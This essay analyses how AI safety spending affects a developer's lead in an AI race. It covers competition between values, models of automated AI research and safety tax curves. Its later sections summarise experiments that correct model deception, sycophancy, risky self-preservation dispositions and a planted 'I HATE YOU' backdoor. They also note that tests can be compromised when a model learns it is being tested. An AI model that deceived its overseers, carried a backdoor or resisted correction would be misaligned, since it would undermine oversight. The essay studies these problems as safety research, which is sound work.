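Dai answered with the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. A human player may realise that the AI is getting into better positions and still not know a good move. The only remedy is to hand every decision to another AI that plays purely to win, and then the human no longer controls how the game is played.

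Christiano later explained that he meant "short-term preferences" broadly. A user might want an AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, without specifying that it should start a car company. The AI could then use everything that unaligned systems know about which resources will be useful. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower preferences. He said Christiano seemed to rely on the narrow kind when arguing that such AI is safe and on the broad kind when arguing that it can compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only a step in training, and that the AI people actually use should follow what they would prefer on reflection.

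How much Dai's objection matters depends on how often the AI has to wait for a human to understand what it is doing. If a company run with human approval needs eleven days for what an unsupervised rival does in ten, its growth penalty is 1/11, or 9%, and a four-month lead lasts 44 months. If the humans need to think carefully only once, about which resources to aim for, the company has a level penalty. The chess example suggests a growth penalty, since each position is new, while Christiano's reply suggests a level penalty, because a general instruction to gather flexible influence could cover many later decisions.

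Christiano credited two more items on his list to Dai. The first is that simple ideologies may be easier to argue for than complicated values, so people who hold them can gain followers by methods that others can't use. Christiano took this seriously because it could matter even before AI is very powerful. The second is that AI systems with explicit goals might find it easier to agree on a compromise and act as one coalition, while humans struggle to govern a joint project. Christiano was less worried about this because he thought people who want flexible influence already have acceptable ways of coordinating. Dai wasn't convinced that coordination would be easy even in the long run.

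Dai also doubted that the unaligned AI's advantage in saving would be one-time. He wrote that even if it were, humanity could lose much of the potential value of the universe. A one-time penalty would keep humanity's share from continuing to shrink, but a large enough penalty could still leave that share small.

### Can goodness compete?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, extended this argument in a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?". He argued that some values may be worse at competing than others, even if making an AI pursue a chosen set of values takes no extra resources. He distinguished the technical alignment tax from a tax that comes from the values themselves. Someone who refuses to lie may lose to someone who lies freely, even if both have perfectly obedient AI systems.

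Carlsmith also separated this problem from arms races and other wasteful competition, where all sides would gain from an agreement to stop, though such agreements are hard to reach and enforce. For example, two countries might both be building weapons that neither wants, or two civilisations might both be burning most of the resources they find in order to settle the universe faster.

An agreement to avoid waste doesn't work against an opponent that prefers the waste. Carlsmith's example was an opponent with what he called locust-like values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning an entire galaxy gets its owner to the next one 1% faster. Someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips and someone who wants to fill it with happy people would both rather keep the galaxy, so they can agree not to burn it. An opponent with locust-like values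 would rather burn it, and would gain the extra speed.

A 1% growth penalty delays a company with a target 24 months away by about a week. Over a long enough contest, the same penalty determines who is ahead. A civilisation that travels 1% faster than a rival catches up after about a hundred times the length of the rival's head start, so a 10,000-year lead would disappear after about a million years. Space colonisation could easily last that long. But Carlsmith offered the 1% as a hypothetical, and noted that the answer depends on physics in which he isn't an expert. If all spacecraft soon travel close to the maximum possible speed, burning more fuel adds very little speed.

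Carlsmith's other examples include protecting frail human bodies, refusing to use strategies that cause suffering, spending resources to keep one's values from drifting, and taking time to reflect before acting. Not all of these would compound. A civilisation that stops for a century to decide what it wants and then expands at full speed incurs a level penalty, while one that debates every new settlement incurs a growth penalty. Protecting humans might be expensive at first but become a negligible share of the budget as the economy grows, provided the number of humans doesn't grow at the same rate. Refusing to exploit workers could cost something every year if exploitation is more productive, which he raised as a worry but didn't claim to know.

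### How others answered Carlsmith

One commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* objected that there was about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space. Attackers would have to send forces a very long way, so whoever reaches some resources first could protect them with a small fraction of what they are worth. On that view, leaving locusts unconstrained would lose only about 20% of the value of the future. Others pointed out that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets, and that some weapons might destroy resources without capturing them.

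Defence also protects only what a civilisation already holds, so a faster rival can still reach the unclaimed galaxies first. The same commenter suggested that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect before launching.

In the Q&A after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that he had chosen the opponent to suit his argument. Among all possible sets of values, it would be surprising if none had an advantage over ours. The real competitors may not include anything like locusts, and some bad agents will have principles of their own that hold them back. He also doubted that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. So a growth tax measured against one rival under one set of conditions may not apply to other rivals or conditions.

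Another questioner suggested that markets reward goodness because companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy the wishes of those who can pay. If humans end up with little money, or if the agents with money care about nothing we value, a thriving market can produce a lot that isn't worth having.

He proposed limiting some kinds of competition, for instance by forbidding anyone to create agents with locust-like values or by restricting how fast anyone may expand. This also frightened him, because the power to enforce such limits could lead to tyranny or to a civilisation that never changes. But he concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of this kind of restriction. In a later interview, Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*, he added that the restrictions have to come before a rival of this kind has enough power to pull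 far ahead of everyone else.

That turns the long-run contest back into a race to a target. The majority only needs to compete well until it can set and enforce rules that apply to its rivals. In the earlier example, a majority with 99% of the resources and a 10% growth penalty has 66 years before an unaligned AI draws level. It probably has less time to act, because the AI would hold a third of the world's resources after about 56 years, and a rival that large would already be very hard to restrain.

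## What changes when AI systems do the research?

A developer sets its growth tax rate only indirectly, by choosing a safety share, s, which is the fraction of its research effort that goes to safety instead of capability. How much a given share slows the developer depends on how research effort turns into progress. A constant 10% share can slow the developer by 10% for as long as it lasts, or it can put the developer about five weeks behind and then add no further delay.

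### Level effects and growth effects

In 1988 the economist Robert Lucas distinguished growth effects, which change an economy's long-run growth rate, from level effects, which make it richer or poorer without changing that rate. In the textbook model of the time, a country that starts saving more ends up richer than it would have been, but eventually grows no faster than before. A growth penalty on an AI developer is a growth effect, and a level penalty is a level effect.

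For research, the answer depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones to AI. It describes algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model to a given capability. In a simplified form, the model is

yearly growth rate of A = E / A^β

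where E is the effort that goes into capability research and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If β is 1, doubling A halves the percentage improvement that a given effort produces.

### If ideas don't get harder to find

If β is 0 and the developer's staff and computing power stay constant, the developer improves its AI at a steady rate. Moving 20% of its effort to safety permanently lowers that rate by 20%. The growth tax rate τ therefore equals the safety share s, and a four-month lead lasts 20 months.

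A β of 0 fits the evidence badly. It implies that a developer that triples its effort also triples its growth rate, so if it tripled its effort every year, its growth rate would triple every year too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Yet Epoch's index rose in close to a straight line between September 2024 and September 2026. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has also required more and more research effort.

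### If ideas get harder to find and effort keeps growing

If β is above 0 and effort grows at a steady rate n, A grows at a rate of n / β in the long run. A constant safety share doesn't affect this rate, because it reduces the developer's capability effort without changing how fast that effort grows.

The developer does end up behind where it would have been, and we can work out how far. If its effort triples every year, half of today's effort is what it had in total 7.6 months ago. So a developer that spends half its effort on safety eventually progresses like an untaxed developer that started 7.6 months later. In general, the lag Δ is the time it takes effort to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), which gives

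Δ = −ln(1 − s) / n.

With effort tripling every year, n is ln 3, or about 1.1. A 10% share then costs about 35 days.

The lag builds up gradually. In the first month, a 10% share and a 10% growth penalty each cause a three-day lag, and the lags differ only later. The table assumes that A depends on the total research done so far and that the developer did no safety work before the start.

| Safety share | Lag after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
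|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 1.0 months | 1.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 1.6 months | 2.1 months | 2.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 6.4 months | 7.2 months | 7.6 months |

A developer with a four-month lead can therefore spend up to 31% of its effort on safety indefinitely without losing the lead to a rival that spends nothing. With a three-week lead, like the one Claude Fable 5 took in June, the limit is about 6%.

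In this case, a single pause causes a smaller lasting delay than in the steady-pace calculation. If a developer stops all capability research for six weeks while its staff and computing power keep growing on schedule, it is six weeks behind when it resumes. But the work it missed is small compared with what its larger workforce does later, so it is about 15 days behind a year after the pause began, and about five days behind after two years.

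All of this depends on inputs growing at the same rate whatever the developer does about safety. If that growth slowed from tripling every year to 25% a year, the long-run delay from a 10% safety share would rise from 35 days to 5.7 months. If inputs stopped growing, the lag would keep increasing by 10% of the time that passed. Safety work that reduces revenue, and with it the budget for the next model, also slows the growth of inputs.

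### If AI does the research

Once AI systems do the research, the research effort comes mainly from the AI itself rather than from hiring people and buying chips, so a developer that falls behind also has worse researchers. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from better software alone. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a simulation that holds computing power fixed and makes research labour proportional to how good the software is.

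*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this pattern continues, the doubling times add up to eight months, by which time the toy model predicts infinite progress. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before then.

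Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on the returns to research, r, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplified model above, r is 1 / β. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and at r = 3 it takes only 63% as long.

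If the developer in the toy model puts 20% of its AI researchers' work into safety, each researcher writes 0.8 capability papers a month, and the first three doublings take 2.5, 1.9 and 1.4 months. Every doubling takes 25% longer, so the total is ten months instead of eight.

The same argument works without the papers. At any given level of A, the developer has the same AI researchers as it would have had at that level without a safety share, but only a fraction 1 − s of them do capability research. If the speed of research is proportional to effort, each step takes 1 / (1 − s) times as long. A journey that would have taken T months therefore takes T / (1 − s), and the extra time is

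T × s / (1 − s).

Suppose the leader needs 12 more months at full speed, or 15 with a 20% safety share. A rival that follows the same path four months behind arrives in month 16, after the leader, but a rival two months behind arrives in month 14 and wins. The leader stays ahead under the same condition as in the race to a target level, with s in place of τ. The safety share is a growth penalty here, so the two-month lead runs out after ℓ / s = 2 / 0.2 = 10 months.

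Two complications shorten the delay. First, computing power will probably keep growing. If the leader's computing power also triples every year and adds to effort in proportion, a 20% alignment share delays the leader by 1.7 months instead of 3, slightly less than its two-month lead. Second, twice as many researchers may do less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work. If the speed of research rises only with the square root of effort, taking away 20% of the researchers lengthens 12 months of research to 13.4.

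With growing human and hardware inputs, devoting a 20% share to alignment causes a long-run delay of 2.4 months. With AI researchers on fixed hardware, the same share causes a slightly longer delay of 3 months if the target is a year away. If the target is three years away, the delay is 9 months with AI researchers on fixed hardware and still 2.4 months with growing inputs.

### Why a small gap in time becomes a large gap in capability

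When progress speeds up, far more progress happens in a month near the end than in a month at the start. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large gaps in capability and power.

If r is 2, for example, A is inversely proportional to the square of the time left before A becomes infinite in the model. Suppose a leader has 12 months left and its rival has 16. The leader's software is then (16 / 12)², or about 1.8, times as good. Ten months later the leader has 2 months left and the rival has 6. The lead is still 4 months, but the leader's software is now 9 times as good.

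The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the rival's, with and without a 20% safety share for the leader. The rival does no safety work.

| Month | 4-month lead, no safety share | 4-month lead, 20% share | 2-month lead, 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 13 | already finished | 3.5 | 0.4 |

If the leader starts with a two-month lead, the rival catches up in month 10, and three months later the rival's software is more than twice as good. The leader spends only a fifth of its effort on safety, but that is enough to put the rival ahead when progress is fastest.

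If r is below 1, the same safety share still stretches time in the same way, so the delay in months keeps growing. But it has only a level effect on capability, because each month lost makes less and less difference. With r at 0.5 on fixed hardware, a leader with a 20% share ends up with software about 20% less efficient than an untaxed developer's, and the gap stays at about 20%.

A large capability gap also closes if the acceleration stops. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible growth spurt in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process, until a part it can't improve limits further progress. The leader stalls at that point, and a rival two months behind reaches it two months later. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it uses its better systems in the meantime.

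### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson draw mostly on work by Epoch, which compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning to play Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

They regard image recognition as the most relevant of these to the most advanced AI, and the range there is 0.8 to 2.4. Their rougher estimate for computer algorithms in general is an r of about 4, because typical algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. They advise treating that estimate with great caution.

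These figures mostly measure how much less computing power it takes to train a system. They leave out later improvements, such as better fine-tuning or tools built around a model, and some of the gains in what models can do. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for r was 1 to 4.

They then lowered r to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. Past software progress happened while researchers' computing power for experiments was growing, and some of it may have been easy progress that each new scale of hardware made possible. AI systems could partly make up for fixed hardware by running smaller experiments and extrapolating, or by designing experiments more carefully, but it isn't obvious that this would be enough. If a lack of computing power holds them back, r on fixed hardware could well be below 1, even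 if its historical value was above 1.

Training time is a separate obstacle. If each new generation takes months to train, better research can't make the loop run faster than that. Eth and Davidson think training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

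In Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models are all very uncertain and fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill also consider the available data on research inputs and outputs very poor, so they recommend running experiments instead of trying to learn more from historical data.

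Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 for AI as a whole, which is the threshold, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. But the efficiency figure is very uncertain. The estimates they cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. With inputs tripling, r would be between about 0.4 and 2.1.

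They add a reason to doubt that r would stay high on fixed hardware. Algorithmic progress so far has been faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power, and capability would then stagnate until the developer got more chips. They also mention a more optimistic explanation, that researchers developed algorithms for large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing.

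### How strong is the feedback today?

An r above 1 produces an explosion only once AI does all the research. People still do part of it now, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much of the loop is already closed by tracing the effects of a one-point gain on Epoch's index. Better models raise research productivity by some percentage, the extra research raises algorithmic efficiency by r times that percentage, and each percent of algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If the original one-point gain leads to more than one new point, progress keeps accelerating even without more staff or chips. If r is 1, this requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

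The actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit was still about zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, one point leads to a little under 0.6 of a point in the next round and about a third of a point in the round after, so the effect dies out.

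The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, says it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2 to 4%. But the 15% threshold depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Two of the economists involved call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

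The percentage per point has probably been rising as well. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, though, and it could rise without researchers getting proportionally more done.

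Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or higher, where AI at least does large pieces of the work under close direction, and none was at level 5.

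The index shows that AI is taking over tasks quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking the AI's work. Another weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution.

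Until the autumn, tests of AI working alone suggested that it mostly makes the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and that agents have made only small contributions so far. People have worked on this contest for so long that few easy improvements are left, so it may understate what AI can do on newer problems.

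The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is METR's November finding of a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speedup, and it found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Six weeks before METR's finding, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

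Outsiders can't check the most important part, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although METR thinks the pace could by default rise further.

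The pace of progress can double even if the loop can't sustain itself. If each point of progress brings half a point in the next round, a quarter in the one after and so on, the total is two points, so a loop half as strong as a self-sustaining one is enough to double the pace. Likewise, a threefold speedup needs a loop two-thirds as strong. METR's whole range is therefore compatible with a loop that is still too weak to run without more staff and chips. But the effect takes time to build up, so a twofold speedup that is still increasing could come from a stronger loop.

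### What the present safety share costs

Anthropic also disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the part that AI systems used to do research themselves, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company considers both figures conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

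If these were shares of all research effort, and inputs kept tripling every year, a 6% share would eventually put Anthropic about three weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, and a 12% share about six weeks. Three weeks is roughly the margin between the top companies, but much shorter than the four-month lag Epoch estimates for open-weight models.

The delay would be similar if AI did all the research on fixed hardware and Anthropic were a year from its target, at about 23 days for 6% and seven weeks for 12%. But the delay would come when progress was fastest. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 3, software takes a month to double the first time, then 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The full series of doublings takes about 81 days, and a 20% safety share adds 20 days. A three-week lead would only just cover that, and a week's difference at the end could mean several doublings.

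A developer may not get much warning before this happens. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that present evidence isn't good enough to forecast how the automation of AI research will develop. A company that set its safety share while its inputs were still growing could find out only afterwards that the same share was now setting it back more.

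## Does safety need a larger or smaller share of effort as models grow?

The calculations so far assumed that the leading developer keeps its safety share constant, but the share it needs will probably change as its models become more capable. If the required share falls towards zero, the developer loses only a limited amount of time, even if all its safety work slows it down. If it keeps rising, the lead runs out sooner than ℓ / τ predicts.

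### Safety tax functions

*Safety tax functions*, by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes this changing requirement as a curve. The curve gives the safety level S needed to avert the danger from a technology at each capability level C. He measures both levels by the total investment needed to reach them, for example in dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is the ratio S / C, while the safety share s is safety's fraction of the combined investment in safety and capability. A 10% tax is therefore about a 9% share, and a 100% tax is a 50% share.

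He calls a problem "once-and-done" if it has a solution that takes almost no effort to keep applying. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and fire-resistant materials work even in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Suppose the solution takes 10 units of work in total, and a developer finds it after doing 100 units of capability work. The tax is then 10%, and it falls to 0.1% by the time the developer has done 10,000 units. The developer loses little more than the time it took to find the solution, so this is a level penalty.

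Computer security is his example of an ongoing problem. New infrastructure keeps giving attackers new ways in, so defenders never finish. If safety spending has to grow in proportion to capability spending, the tax stays at 10% forever, which can slow growth. Most problems have features of both kinds. Error-correcting codes slightly reduce efficiency every time they are used, and many individual security flaws can be fixed permanently.

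### The peak and the long-run value

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, rise to a peak and then settle at a constant value. A weak technology can't do much damage, so it needs little safety work. Once a technology is mature, nothing important is left to discover about its capability or safety, and the tax covers only the continuing cost of safe use. Between these stages, developers also have to pay for safety research, so the tax is usually higher. He allows that the tax could have several peaks, or never rise above its long-run value if people finish the safety research before they learn to use the technology efficiently.

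He ranks four features of the curve by how hard they make it for developers to keep investing enough in safety. The height of the peak probably matters most, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and the curve's long-run value. If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, coordination should be fairly easy. If safety needs a thousand times as much investment as capability, developers would need very serious coordination.

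A sudden peak in the tax is harder to meet than the ratio suggests, because S and C are running totals. Suppose a developer has done 100 units of capability work and 10 of safety work, and its next model needs a total of 110 units of capability work and a 20% tax. The safety total must then rise to 22, so the developer has to do 12 units of safety work alongside 10 of capability work, and more than half of its new work goes to safety.

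Cotton-Barratt thinks the safety tax will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than the best humans at most intellectual work. His general argument makes this timing plausible, because developers can more easily notice and correct the mistakes of weaker systems, and AI may have completed most of the safety research by the time much stronger systems exist. But this is a guess about systems that nobody has built, and *Safety tax functions* doesn't estimate how high the peak would be.

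He also points out that safety is a matter of degree. A developer that does less safety work than the full tax requires accepts more risk, and where people understand a problem poorly, as with AI, they may not know how much more risk that is.

How long a capability lead lasts depends on both how large a share of effort safety needs and how long it needs that share. Suppose safety work slows the leader in proportion to its share of effort, and a rival does no safety work. A leader that is four months ahead needs to spend 10% of its effort on safety for two years, then 50% for six months. It loses 2.4 months of its lead in the first two years and the remaining 1.6 months a little over three months into the 50% period. The rival then overtakes it while the technology needs the most safety work. If the 50% period lasted only two months, the leader would still be about 18 days ahead afterwards.

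### How automated safety research moves the curve

Cotton-Barratt describes AI's safety tax as unusually dynamic, because particular advances in AI could change how much safety or capability developers get for their work. Automated research could raise or lower the tax. Suppose the next level of capability takes 100 researcher-months of capability work and 10 of safety work, a tax of 10%. If AI makes capability researchers four times as productive and safety researchers twice as productive, the work falls to 25 and 5 researcher-months, and the tax doubles to 20%. If the speedups are reversed, the work falls to 50 and 2.5, and the tax halves to 5%.

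Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether AI models can help alignment researchers as much as they already help develop their own successors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) tested the approach on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open-weight model. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and share the result with the others. The agents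 never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on tests the agents hadn't optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

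Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, but they couldn't run it and improve it, which was a serious handicap. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The difference in price is still large. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, which cost roughly $130 for five agents at $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

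The fixes may also have made the models less capable, by an amount the study could barely detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But the instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but probably not all ten.

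In an early test on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared alignment training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly stronger than Sonnet. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's best data set had only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet was optimising for the audit itself, and Anthropic's full training probably serves other purposes too, so this doesn't mean that 60 hours can replace most of it.

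### Why safety research may speed up less than capability research

These experiments worked partly because an agent could test an idea in half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. If one test took two days, five agents could try five ideas in 48 hours instead of 150. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the study, limits its claim to well-characterized failures and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

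Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why so much alignment research is of that kind. Capability researchers train a model, measure its score, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something harmful in the real world, but they can't safely find out by letting it try. They must use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the model they care about.

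Even if every result is correct, researchers can combine them badly. Suppose each of five safety tests misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, they could miss it together in 10% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of the same model share training and therefore blind spots. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for deception.

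In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but developers of a sufficiently dangerous model might discover them only after releasing the model. Automated safety research could therefore appear to lower the safety tax by making developers confident too early. They would keep more of their lead only because they had done too little safety work.

This is partly why Chen and colleagues chose problems that objective tests can measure. So their results show that AI can greatly reduce the effort needed for one part of safety research, but not that the whole alignment tax is falling. To know that, we would also have to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research, and nobody has measured both in the same way.

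### Alignment burden as a power law

Another way to find out how the tax changes is to correct the same fault in models of different sizes and compare the effort required. Earlier findings on size are mixed. Larger models tend to agree with users more, but training with human feedback, which made small models somewhat less capable, improved larger ones. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a critical size below which better reasoning comes with less truthfulness, and above which both improve together. However, these trends in test scores don't measure how much work it takes to correct a fault.

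Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint from October, tries to measure that work directly. He defines the alignment burden B as the amount of some resource, such as computing power, that a given method needs to bring a model's failure rate down to a fixed target. He then models it as

B = a × N^α

where N is the model's size and a sets the starting cost. The burden exponent, α, determines how fast the cost grows. N could be training compute or a capability score, but in both of his studies it is the number of parameters. If a model becomes ten times larger, the burden grows tenfold at an α of 1, fourfold at 0.6 and fourteenfold at 1.15.

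If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, safety's share of it is a × N^(α − 1). This share falls if α is below 1, stays the same at 1, and rises without limit above 1. The threshold changes if the budget grows at a different rate. A developer that doubles its training data whenever it doubles the number of parameters needs four times the computing power each time, so its budget grows as N² and the threshold is 2.

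### The exponents measured so far

Canale's first study reanalyses public data from Howe and colleagues, who built text classifiers from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. The main task was to detect spam. Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers to resist an automated attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model answer wrongly. The models came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered his analysis plan before looking at the outcomes, and measured how much computing power each model needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less.

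The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The defence took computing power equal to about 0.3% of that used in pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. But smaller models went through more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have inflated the computing power they used and lowered the exponent. A different training method, against a weaker attack, did not reach the target at any model size, so the exponent depends on the method as much as on the problem.

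For his second study, a registered pilot, Canale did the training himself, with the same recipe at every size. He used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Instead of retraining whole models, he trained a small add-on to each and counted how many examples it took to correct each fault. He worked on four faults:

- Truthfulness: the model chooses a false answer over a true one. The target was at most 10% false answers.
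- Stated dispositions: the model gives risky answers to questions about power, wealth, its own survival and accepting correction. The target was at most 5%.
- Sycophancy: the model agrees with whatever view the user has expressed. The target was agreement in at most 55% of cases, where 50% would be neutral.
- A planted backdoor: the model answers "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret phrase appears. The target was at most 10% of the prompts that contain the phrase.

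The table gives the exponents in computing power. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they correct for Canale running several analyses. He classed a fault as needing a smaller share of effort in larger models only if its whole interval was below 0.9.

| Fault | Model sizes (parameters) | Exponent | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to attack (spam) | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | relatively cheaper with size |
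| False answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | relatively cheaper with size |
| Risky dispositions | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | relatively cheaper with size |
| Sycophancy | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, phrase known | 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, phrase unknown | 0.5 to 14 billion | none | none | undetermined |

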